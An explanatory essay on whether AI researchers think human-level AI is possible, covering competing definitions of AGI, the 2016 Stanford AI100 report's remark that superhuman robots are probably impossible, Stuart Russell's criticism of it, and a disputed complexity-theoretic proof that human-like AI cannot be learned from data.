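# Do AI Researchers Think Human-Level AI Is Possible, and Does Their Answer Affect Safety Research?

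## What it means to say that human-level AI is possible

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. John McCarthy coined the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the proposal for a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, and he and his colleagues had in mind a machine with all of human intelligence. Over the next fifty years the phrase came to cover chess programs and spam filters too, and in 2001 a group of researchers who still wanted to build human-level AI looked for a new name for it. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. A physicist, Mark Gubrud, had already used the term in 1997, but hardly anybody had noticed. This history comes from *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. AGI is now the most common name for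 human-level AI, while "superintelligence" means AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work.

Researchers have never agreed on whether human-level AI is possible. The worry behind the dispute is that a field that thinks it is impossible will neglect its risks, since people have little reason to work on preventing harm from a machine they believe can never exist. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this worry in criticizing a 2016 expert report. If the field is wrong, safety research will have started late or not at all.

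### Four meanings of "possible"

How fair that worry is depends on what exactly the field denies. People who argue about human-level AI use "possible" in at least four ways:

- Human-level AI is possible *at all*: no law of nature or logic stands in the way, however long the work takes.
- It is possible *by some foreseeable method*: researchers can already describe a line of work that would get there, even if nobody has carried it out.
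- It is possible *by current methods*: more of what the leading companies do today, which is mostly training very large neural networks on very large amounts of data, would be enough.
- It is possible *by a given date*, such as 2040.

Anyone who thinks current methods are enough must also accept that a foreseeable method exists, and therefore that human-level AI is possible. The reverse doesn't follow at either step. The question of when it will arrive is somewhat separate. Someone can expect human-level AI by 2040 through an unforeseen breakthrough, while someone else can believe current methods are enough but expect the money or electricity to run out first.

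Suppose a roboticist named Ingrid thinks that brains are physical objects that produce human intelligence, so some arrangement of matter can do it, and she sees no reason why only evolution could find that arrangement. She therefore says human-level AI is possible in principle. But she also thinks human intelligence depends on facts about learning in the brain that nobody has discovered, and she can't name a research programme that is heading towards them. So she says human-level AI isn't possible with current methods or any foreseeable ones, or by 2050. These answers are consistent, but a journalist who interviewed her could write either "roboticist says human-level AI is possible" or "roboticist rules out human-level AI".

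Ingrid's "no" about 2050 also leaves out how likely she thinks it is. Perhaps she means a 3% chance, because somebody might stumble on the answer. Whether 3% is enough to justify safety research depends on how bad the harm could be, but someone who hears only "no" has no reason to consider that.

Forecasts can also seem to conflict because they refer to different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three dates: when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that made it; when people use it widely; and when it visibly changes the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

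### What counts as human level

All four claims use the term "human-level AI", and people don't agree on what that means either. The broadest definitions require a machine to do every intellectual task that humans can. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which compares the definitions of Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, points out that each could be referring to the best person at a task, a random person or an average one. The choice matters a lot, because a machine that matched the best living mathematician, lawyer and poet would be far more capable than any individual who has ever lived, and some people would call it a superintelligence.

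In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set a more modest standard, the abilities of a well-educated adult. They deliberately left out the combined know-how of everyone in the economy. They split the adult's mental abilities into ten groups, worth 10% each, and adapted the tests that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with no points for storing new long-term memories. Models have improved considerably since then.

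Other definitions are based on paid work. Nils Nilsson wrote in 2005 that human-level systems "should be able to perform the tasks for which humans get paid". OpenAI's charter requires only "most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society rewards. Under such a definition, a machine could become human-level, or stop being so, because the labour market changed.

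Whole occupations are a harder test than single tasks. A nurse's job combines paperwork, judgement, conversation and lifting people out of bed, so a machine could do nine-tenths of the tasks in a hospital and still be unable to fill any of the jobs. One early poll of experts asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Later surveys used the same term with a different meaning, which Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, describes as unaided machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In such surveys, the wording alone can move the typical answer by decades.

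Finally, some people think that no level of performance is enough, because real intelligence requires understanding, or even conscious experience. On this view, a machine could pass every test and still only simulate intelligence, so a person could confidently say that human-level AI will never exist even as machines take over every job. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) set this view aside in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* because it offers no test that an engineer could fail.

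Whether AGI is already here, yet to come or impossible can depend entirely on how it is defined. DeepMind researchers published a scheme called "Levels of AGI" that grades systems by how general they are and how well they perform. Aguilera Briones notes that the leading language models already count as "Emerging AGI" under this scheme, but that no public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level closest to what most people mean by the term. Goldfeder and colleagues mark a definition from the same scheme "not feasible", since no system with finite resources could perform at or above human level across so wide a range of tasks.

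The "never" deserves a closer look because one of the paper's four authors is Yann LeCun, among the best-known AI researchers. Part of the argument rests on machine learning's "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no single method is best for every problem. If a system spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each task goes to zero. That's a decent argument against a machine that excels at everything computable, but not against one that does what people do, since people also run on finite energy. The authors don't think AI will stay weak, and they want the field to aim for systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. The summary "LeCun says AGI is not feasible" would therefore match the paper's wording but suggest almost the opposite of what the paper implies for safety.

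### The claim that it has already arrived

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics at the University of California San Diego, published a comment in *Nature*. In its title, they asked whether AI already has human-level intelligence and answered that the evidence is clear. According to Erika Johnson, who described the comment for the university, they define general intelligence by breadth (ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within them). They think people wrongly demand more than this. In their view, a general intelligence needn't be perfect, since people misremember things and make mistakes, and it needn't master every subject, work like a brain or have a body.

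They sort their evidence into three levels. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy, roughly what Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game tests. In a March 2025 experiment by other San Diego researchers, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. They argue that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, had reached the first two levels, and that we don't require more than this to consider each other generally intelligent. As Chen puts it, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

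In *AI and the human mind*, one of the replies published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and his colleagues compare people and language models by their outputs, as if both were black boxes, when only people are mysterious. Vannacci argues that engineers built the models and know they run on statistical prediction of text, so there is no need to bring in intelligence to explain what the models do. Vannacci adds that AGI is not impossible in principle, but that establishing it would take behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

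Vannacci thinks human-level AI is possible but not already here. However, it's hard to see what machine could ever meet his condition, because engineers will nearly always know the operating principle of a machine they designed, if "predicts text" counts as one. His answer, of sorts, is that we get the concept of intelligence from people, so we don't have to justify applying it to them. That may settle whether to call the machines intelligent, but it has little bearing on what they can do, which is where the risks come from.

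Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a more testable complaint in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their letter to *Nature*. They argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen's group replaced this with success on benchmarks, which companies can train for. They also dismiss AI proofs of open mathematical problems as fast recombination of known techniques.

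Recent results count against parts of this. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous questions in mathematics. The company said that an unreleased model had found the proof and a second model had formalised and checked it. The same month, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results on a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the goal and the rules by trial and error, which is fairly close to competence in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI's new model Astra scored 62.7% with a standard set-up and 99.9% with one that let it keep its own hidden reasoning from move to move. In the second set-up it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human, still declined to call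 Astra AGI, because the games are small and closed, unlike the real world.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither specified a definition or a test. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said in Information Age that he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that AGI came with the first large language models, which he says were general from the start but not very good.

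### Who gets counted as an expert

Because "human-level AI" can mean so many things, it matters who is asked. The largest surveys go to people who have published at AI conferences. They know the technology well, but most work on a narrow part of it, and forecasting the whole field is a different skill. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. They also cite a small dataset of old predictions in which AGI always seems to be about 15 to 25 years away.

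Another approach is to ask the fellows of a learned society. Fellows are elected for distinguished past work, so they are older on average, and many built their reputations when talk of human-level AI was bad for a career. Ben Goertzel, who was promoting AGI at the time, told Musser that in the 1990s people thought you were "a nutcase" for discussing real thinking machines. One would guess that fellows lean towards caution, partly from habit and partly because they watched earlier booms collapse, which is real evidence. But this is a guess about incentives and shouldn't be treated as a measured bias.

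Company staff have the big advantage of seeing systems months before anyone else does. They also tend to own shares, and their employers raise money on the promise of AGI. But financial incentives don't always favor declaring AGI early. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes an October 2025 agreement under which Microsoft kept special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared AGI, which gave Microsoft a reason to hope for a late declaration.

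Forecasters may know little about AI, but they have practice in making numerical predictions about future events. Forecasting websites need questions with a clear answer, so they replace "AGI" with a narrower milestone, which Sarma and colleagues think probably makes the predicted dates too early. Participants may also be disproportionately technology enthusiasts. And a good record on questions about next year doesn't guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event. In one tournament, specialists and forecasters with excellent records argued for months about the risks of AI and still disagreed substantially.

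### When a report becomes the field's position

No professional society, conference or company has the authority to declare what AI researchers as a whole believe. When Huang announced that AGI had arrived, the psychologist Gary Marcus called it "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. His objection is fair, but nobody else had the authority to settle the question either. The closest thing to a judge was the expert panel that, under that same Microsoft agreement, would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. By September 2026 a fixed term had replaced the AGI trigger, 虎嗅网 reports, and Brockman was telling journalists that AGI had become more of a spiritual concept.

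Outsiders still need an answer, but a minister's adviser or a newspaper reporter can't interview five thousand researchers, so they look for a document to cite. A document is easier to cite if a famous university or academy hosts the work, if other researchers recognise its authors, and if it presents its conclusions as those of a panel. It is easier still if nobody of equal standing has published the opposite. Such a report then functions as an official position, meaning that outsiders can reasonably take it as the field's view, although researchers never voted on it and most of them may not have read it.

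For any definition of AGI, Aguilera Briones proposes asking who wrote it, what they stand to gain, who can check it and who may revise it. The same questions apply to an official position. A few people usually draft the sentence that everyone later quotes, and they may well have had a particular meaning of "possible" in mind. If they wrote "not with foreseeable methods" and newspapers print "impossible", researchers have nowhere to request a correction.

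## The 2016 Stanford report that called superhuman machines probably impossible

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, is a report by seventeen experts on how AI might change a typical North American city over the next fifteen years. Most of it is about topics such as self-driving cars, medical records and online tutoring. Near the beginning, though, the panel wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell objected to this remark.

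The study, AI100 for short, is a Stanford University project whose organisers plan to assemble a new panel every five years for at least a century. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, proposed it. In 2008, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), he had convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. In *Reflections and Framing*, the memo that set out the new project, Horvitz (2014) explained that a single study could hardly deal with everything that panel had raised. Stanford accepted his proposal in June 2014, and the project began that December. Eric and Mary Horvitz created an endowment that is supposed to pay for the work for as long as Stanford exists (Nanowerk, 2016).

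A standing committee of seven people, including Horvitz, chose the topic of the first report and recruited its authors. The committee asked them to describe the advances likely by 2030 and the effects on daily life in cities, and to recommend how engineers and lawmakers should respond. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the panel. Most of its members were AI researchers at universities or companies, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. A few came from economics, law and public policy.

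*A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) describes how the report was written. Barbara Grosz of Harvard, who chaired the standing committee, had expected to have several years for planning, but the committee hurried because public interest in AI was growing so fast. The panel was less varied in geography and discipline than its organisers wanted. Its members brainstormed online, drafted their sections in one day at a conference in February 2016, and finished that summer. They decided to give little weight to views they considered too optimistic or too pessimistic, because they wanted a sober account from people at the centre of the field.

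The report came from a Stanford panel, so it could easily be mistaken for the field's official position. The New York Times and the BBC covered it. Grosz and Stone add that it helped shape a series of White House workshops on AI, and that the prime minister of Finland invited Stone to speak when announcing a national AI strategy.

### Three claims and their evidence

The panel made three easily confused claims that are relevant to human-level AI. In consecutive sentences of the executive summary, it said that it "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future. The remark about superhuman robots is in the third sentence of the overview, where the panel contrasts real AI with films and novels.

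Both sentences in the summary are about the near future, so someone who expected superintelligence in 2060 could have agreed with them. In the remark about robots, "on the horizon" is also about timing, but "probably even possible" has no time limit. Taken literally, it means that such machines probably can't exist.

The panel had some indirect evidence for its claim about imminent threats. AI systems in 2016 were specialized. Each application took "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction", and none of the approaches the panel considered amounted to a "general purpose" AI. If engineers need years to give a machine each new skill, no machine is about to gain all the skills it would need to overpower people. This was a decent argument about 2016 but a much weaker one about 2030. Single language models now hold conversations, write software and prove theorems, so the premise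 that each skill takes years of separate work failed well within the fifteen years the panel was considering.

The panel gave no separate evidence for the claim about goals. Etzioni had made a similar point two years earlier, in an article quoted in UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He wrote that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy", and that expecting an AI to act for its own purposes is like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. This argument is hard to reconcile with the panel's account of intelligence. The panel put calculators and human brains on a single spectrum and wrote that the difference between them is "not one of kind, but of scale, speed, degree of autonomy, and generality". If autonomy comes in degrees, engineers can presumably build machines with more of it, and many customers would pay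 for a machine that could pursue a goal for weeks without supervision.

The panel gave no argument or reference for its sentence about superhuman robots. If anything, its chapter on employment suggests the opposite. The panel thought it "highly unlikely" that AI would replace all human jobs within a single generation, which is again a claim about timing. But it also warned that, in the long run, most citizens' labour might no longer pay for an acceptable standard of living. That would be surprising if machines always stayed far below human level.

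The people in charge don't seem to have regarded the remark as a finding. At their last meeting, the panel members chose their main messages, which appear in the margins of the report. The message beside this passage is about people getting used to talking to their smartphones. Grosz and Stone later listed ten of the most important messages without mentioning superhuman robots. Horvitz (2016), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides from that December, has a page on fears about the "rise of the machines" that quotes both sentences from the executive summary but omits the one about robots. He may have run out of room, or he may have thought the other two were easier to defend.

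### The reactions of September 2016

MIT Technology Review's *AI Wants to Be Your Bro, Not Your Foe* (2016), published the day the report was released, presented the report partly as a rebuttal to recent alarm about AI. Much of that alarm came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and from famous people he had persuaded, such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

Etzioni called the report "a coming-of-age moment for the field". He thought the extreme hype about AI was wrong and the fearmongering was "not based on any data". He hoped to influence thoughtful people and expected the extremists to ignore him. Ronald Arkin, a Georgia Tech professor who studies autonomous weapons, was also pleased and said the report was a change from the "experts of doom".

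Etzioni had a point about data, since nobody can collect statistics on machines that don't exist. But the panel had no data on superhuman machines either, and it still told the public that they were probably impossible.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which studies technologies that might threaten humanity's existence, singled out this sentence. He agreed with the panel about the opportunities but called its claim about superhuman robots "controversial and viewed by some AI researchers as too pessimistic". He also thought the panel had too hastily dismissed the risk of unforeseen advances.

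Russell's first response, in 2016, was milder than his later one. He told the magazine by e-mail that he agreed with the panel that there was no imminent threat. But he thought the panel implied there was no long-term risk when it dismissed people who had raised long-term concerns, and he disagreed with that. The magazine quoted nothing from him about whether superhuman machines were possible.

### Russell's criticism in 2019

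By 2019 that had become Russell's main complaint. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, his IEEE Spectrum article based on his book *Human Compatible*, lists the reasons people give for not worrying. One is that nobody will ever achieve superintelligence. Russell was surprised to hear this from AI researchers, and he quoted the report's sentence about superhuman robots.

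Stuart Russell wrote that, to his knowledge, this was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly held that "human-level or superhuman AI is impossible", and that they had done so during a period of very rapid progress. He compared them to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had been fooling everyone and had always known there would never be a cure. He described the claim as a reversal and pointed out that the panel gave no arguments or evidence for it. He also wondered what evidence there could be that "no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain".

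He suspected that the main motive was tribalism, with researchers defending their field against what felt like an attack. He thought that calling superhuman machines probably impossible was a strange defense, because it amounts to saying that the field will never achieve its own goals.

Russell is right that the panel offered no argument. The rest of his criticism depends on what the panel meant.

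### What "a race of superhuman robots" means

Russell's paraphrase changes the panel's "a race of superhuman robots" to "human-level or superhuman AI", and it drops the panel's "probably" to say "impossible".

The panel's phrase suggests a population of physical machines that are better than people at everything and perhaps reproduce themselves. Human-level AI doesn't require any of this. A program in a data centre that could do the work of any lawyer, engineer or novelist would count, even if it couldn't pick up a cup. The panel also had doubts specific to robots. It expected the high cost of reliable mechanical parts to restrict them to narrow jobs for the foreseeable future. The sentence opens with "Unlike in the movies", so it's fairly natural to read it as a remark about film plots. On this reading, a panel member could have believed human-level AI was possible and still signed the report.

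However, there is good reason to think Russell's step from superhuman to human-level is fair. If engineers built a program that did intellectual work exactly as well as a capable person, they could run it on faster chips to do a year's work in a month, or run ten thousand copies that worked together. Either would be superhuman in an important sense. The panel's list of what separates brains from calculators begins with scale and speed, which engineers know how to increase. So someone who thinks superhuman AI is impossible should probably think the same of human-level AI, unless they can explain why progress would stop at the human level and why faster hardware wouldn't help.

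The panel wrote the sentence to reassure readers who had seen frightening films. That reassurance would have been misleading if its members had thought superhuman software was quite possible and only the robot bodies were not, because what frightens people in these films is mostly the machines' intelligence.

Grosz and Stone's later wording clarifies their view a little. In 2018 they wrote that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction", which sounds like a denial, but in the same article they called generalised intelligence "much further from realization" than specialised AI. People don't usually say that about something they consider impossible. To illustrate the distance, they wrote that a machine that can drive a car still can't fold laundry, because the two tasks need very different algorithms. That argument applies to the methods of 2018 and doesn't rule out a future method that could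 handle both.

The most charitable interpretation is that the panel meant "not by any method we can foresee" but wrote something stronger. Its description of intelligence as a matter of degree and its chapter on jobs both support this interpretation. But readers could hardly be expected to infer it, and newspapers and politicians had only the published sentence to rely on.

### How much "probably" concedes

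Russell quotes the word "probably" but then writes as if the panel hadn't used it. This is a little unfair, though the word is a weaker defense of the panel than it might seem.

Suppose a panel member meant that she was 90% sure superhuman machines were impossible. That leaves a 10% chance that they are possible. Say she also thinks that, if they are possible, there is an even chance of somebody building them this century, and that if somebody does, there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe. Her overall probability of catastrophe is then

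0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005,

or one in 200. These numbers are invented, and she might well think that each of them is too high. But one in 200 is a lot when the catastrophe could include the end of humanity, and she would reach that figure while sincerely believing that superhuman machines are probably impossible. So the sentence doesn't support the conclusion that nobody needs to study the risk, even if it is true.

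The cancer comparison is weaker for the same reason, since the biologists in Russell's example were certain. It also holds only if the whole field was working towards human-level AI, as cancer researchers all work towards treatments. But many AI researchers in 2016 wanted better machine translation or safer cars, and could have had successful careers without caring about human-level AI. A closer comparison might be a group of cancer biologists who say there will probably never be one pill that cures every cancer. Other biologists might disagree, but nobody would accuse the group of betraying its field.

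However, the panel described AI as a science that studies intelligence by building it. If that is the goal, it is strange to say in passing that the most ambitious version of it is probably impossible.

### Whether anyone had said it before

Russell said this was a first "to my knowledge", but that is wrong if the claim is about individuals. Terry Winograd, who had written one of the most famous early programs for understanding English, argued in a 1986 book with Fernando Flores that people cannot construct machines that behave intelligently. People outside the panel also held this view in 2016. A quarter of the 80 AAAI fellows who answered a poll by Etzioni that year chose "never" for the arrival of superintelligence, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*.

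Russell has a better case if he meant statements by official panels. The obvious precedent is the panel that Horvitz convened in 2008. AAAI lists 25 members, nine of whom later worked on the AI100 report. Etzioni, Stone, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes and Milind Tambe joined the study panel, and Horvitz, Grosz, Alan Mackworth and Tom Mitchell sat on the standing committee. AAAI asked the 2008 panel to consider the prospect that machines would match or surpass human intelligence in various ways, and to respond to concerns about losing control of them.

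The AAAI panel met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", in which computers would design computers more intelligent than themselves, and those would design better ones still. The members were also sceptical of large-scale loss of control. One of the panel's three subgroups suggested telling the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

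None of this is a claim that human-level AI is impossible. An intelligence explosion takes more than human-level AI, because each generation of machines has to quickly improve on the last. Someone could reject the idea of an explosion and still expect human-level AI in fifty years. The panel also spoke of low likelihood, so it didn't go as far as the 2016 report. Russell's critics therefore can't cite it as an earlier official panel that did, though one may exist.

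The same comparison makes "volte-face" look exaggerated. Many of the same people had been publicly sceptical of the dramatic scenarios since 2009, and in 2016 they added the word "possible". The earlier panel's reasons are no easier to examine. Horvitz and Selman called their document an interim report and said that the final one had not yet appeared. Three years later they republished it in a book as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), and AAAI's page about the panel still has only the chairs' report, some slides and a newspaper article.

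Horvitz has also summarised the 2009 discussions in different ways. The interim report described overall scepticism, while his December 2016 slides mention "differences" over concerns about superintelligence. These could both be accurate if most members were sceptical and a few were not. But a reader who saw only the interim report would think the experts agreed, rather than being split as the slides suggest.

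### Whether tribalism explains it

Some evidence supports Russell's suspicion about motives. The AI100 panel complained of "scare-mongering" and warned that misunderstandings about AI could fuel opposition to useful technology. Horvitz had asked in his 2014 memo whether anxiety about machines taking control might slow or stop important research. People who worried about such opposition or delays had a reason to play down superintelligence.

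But wanting to prevent a panic is not quite tribalism, since a researcher who sincerely thinks the danger is remote will naturally want to calm people down. Tribalism also doesn't explain very well why the report called superhuman machines probably impossible. Saying they were "not on the horizon" would have protected the field just as effectively and been much easier to justify. A more ordinary explanation is that one person drafted a dismissive line about films, and sixteen colleagues who were mainly interested in hospitals and cars didn't object. This is a guess, as Russell's explanation is, and the fact that they had months to remove the line counts against it.

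### What research the panel asked for

The panel made three general recommendations. Governments should acquire more technical expertise in AI. They should also remove obstacles to research on the "fairness, security, privacy, and social impacts" of AI systems, such as American computer-crime and copyright laws that might deter academics from taking commercial systems apart to examine them. Public and private funders should spend more on studying AI's effects on society, because the panel thought society was "underinvesting" in this research.

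The panel included methods to assess and affect the safety of AI among the research that deserved funding. In the section on robotics, it noted that a robot learning by trial and error must explore without harming itself or others, which is a real problem in safety research. It also worried that excessive fear of AI would hinder work on safety and reliability. But these passages are about products that might malfunction, such as a car or a medical device. None of the panel's three recommendations or the eleven active areas of AI research it described is about keeping control of machines more capable than people.

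Both of the project's earlier documents had recommended more safety research. In 2009 the AAAI panel, though sceptical, wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to avoid surprises. Some members also wanted technical work on what an intelligence explosion would be, how likely it was and what risks it carried. Horvitz's 2014 memo listed "Loss of control of AI systems" as one of eighteen topics for AI100 to study. He asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about, and what research would help people understand and prevent them. He thought the research was worth doing even if it showed the fears to be baseless.

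In 2009 and 2014, doubts about the danger came with a request to study it. The 2016 report contained no such request. The report's scope is a simpler explanation for this than the belief that superhuman machines are probably impossible. The standing committee had asked about city life up to 2030, so the panel could leave out superintelligence without having any view on whether it was possible. Military AI, which nobody thought impossible, was also outside the scope, but the standing committee told readers in its preface that the report left it out and that the subject was important. The panel's only comment on superhuman robots was that they were probably not possible, which gave readers no reason to think that anything was missing.

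Stone and Horvitz have since given the long term more weight. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), which Stone co-wrote, describes both the short-term and long-term effects of AI as "of critical importance". Its first recommendation is to invest deeply in research on what AI systems can and can't do.

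## A claimed proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

The Stanford panel gave no argument for its remark that superhuman machines were probably impossible. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) published what they called a formal proof of a related claim, that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". Roughly, this means it would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

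The six authors, who work in cognitive science, computer science and philosophy, were reacting to AI companies that describe AGI as inevitable and close. They accept that thinking is a kind of computation, so some possible program would behave like a person. But they claim that nobody can find such a program in a realistic amount of time by training on data.

### Dr. Ingenia's problem

The claimed proof involves an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Ingenia can keep drawing examples, each of which pairs a situation with something a person did in it. A distribution D determines how often each pair turns up. A string of n zeros and ones describes each situation, so n measures how complicated situations can get. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the subset that counts as human-like in situation s.

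Ingenia also has a limit, K, on the length of the program. The task is to find a program A, no longer than K, for which

Pr[A(s) is in Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program's probability must exceed it. This margin may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than some fixed inverse power of n, such as 1/n or 1/n².

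This is a very low bar. Suppose a colleague asks whether you have finished a report, and 50 of the 1,000 things you could do next would be normal for a person. A program that acts at random would do something normal 5% of the time. If every situation were like this one and n were 1,000, a program would meet the bar by doing something normal 5.1% of the time, which beats chance by 1/n.

The authors also make the task easier in other ways. Ingenia's data contain no errors, and any learning method is allowed, including ones nobody has invented yet. Training can even fail most of the time, as long as it works reasonably often.

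### What "intractable" means

Computer scientists call a problem of size n tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². If every method needs more than that, the problem is intractable. When n is 10, n² is 100 and 2ⁿ is 1,024. When n is 100, n² is only 10,000, but 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, and a computer carrying out a billion billion steps per second would need about 40,000 years to finish. Raising n to 110 would increase that to about 40 million years, so a faster computer hardly helps.

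Intractability, though, describes how quickly the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, not the size at which solving it becomes impractical. People solve small cases of intractable problems every day.

The proof also depends on an unproven assumption. Van Rooij and her colleagues show that Ingenia's problem is "NP-hard", meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as a giant sudoku. Nearly all computer scientists think that some of these problems can't be solved quickly, but nobody had proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, when the paper came out. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, says there isn't even a viable approach to settling it. Since Ingenia's methods can use random sampling, the proof needs the slightly stronger assumption that randomised methods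 can't solve these problems quickly either. It seems fair to grant both assumptions, because if human-level AI required somebody to disprove them, that would be an excellent reason to expect it never to arrive.

### The reduction

The paper argues that Ingenia's problem is hard by connecting it to a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be hard. In this puzzle, which the paper calls Perfect-vs-Chance, you see samples that each pair a string x with a single digit y, either 0 or 1. You also know that either some short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to say which is true.

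Telling the two cases apart is hard, even though they are very different. A perfect program, if one exists, could be any of an enormous number of short programs, and failing to find it doesn't show that it doesn't exist.

The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose somebody has a fast learning method, M, that solves Ingenia's problem.
2. Give M the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a situation and each y as a human behaviour. M returns a program.
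3. Test that program on fresh samples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If M is fast, the whole procedure is fast, and it will almost always give the right answer. M would then solve a puzzle that, given the assumption, no fast method can solve, so M can't exist. The authors call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

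They conclude from it that any AI people build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. If you think your AI is very human-like, they write, "then you are not testing it critically enough". They apply this conclusion to single abilities, such as language and perception, as well as to whole minds. They also don't think engineers could build a mind piece by piece, because if making and combining the pieces were tractable, making the whole would be too.

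The theorem does not affect the first of the four senses of "possible", since the authors grant that a suitable program exists. If the theorem were sound, it would rule out current and future methods as routes to human-level AI insofar as they learn by imitating people. It would therefore also rule out any early date for human-level AI that relies on those methods.

But the proof wouldn't rule out every foreseeable method. The authors say that Ingenia may use any means at all, but in the formal problem the only information comes from examples of behaviour. An engineer who scanned a brain and copied its wiring would have more information, as would one who trained a system by trial and error against a program that checks mathematical proofs. An AI also doesn't have to be human-like to be human-level. A machine that proves theorems no person can prove behaves very differently from a human, but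 is no less capable for that.

### Where the proof goes wrong

The main trouble is in step 2. Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, explained it in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024), a reply that the same journal later accepted. In the description of Ingenia's problem, D is the distribution of what people do in various situations, but in the proof of the theorem, D is any distribution that a fast program can generate. A method that learns human behaviour only has to work on human behaviour. There is no reason to expect it to work on Hirahara's puzzles, which have nothing to do with people, and its failure on them would not show that it fails on human behaviour.

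The proof shows only that no fast method can learn from *every* such distribution, which computer scientists have known roughly since the 1980s. It doesn't rule out a fast method that can learn from the particular distribution humans produce.

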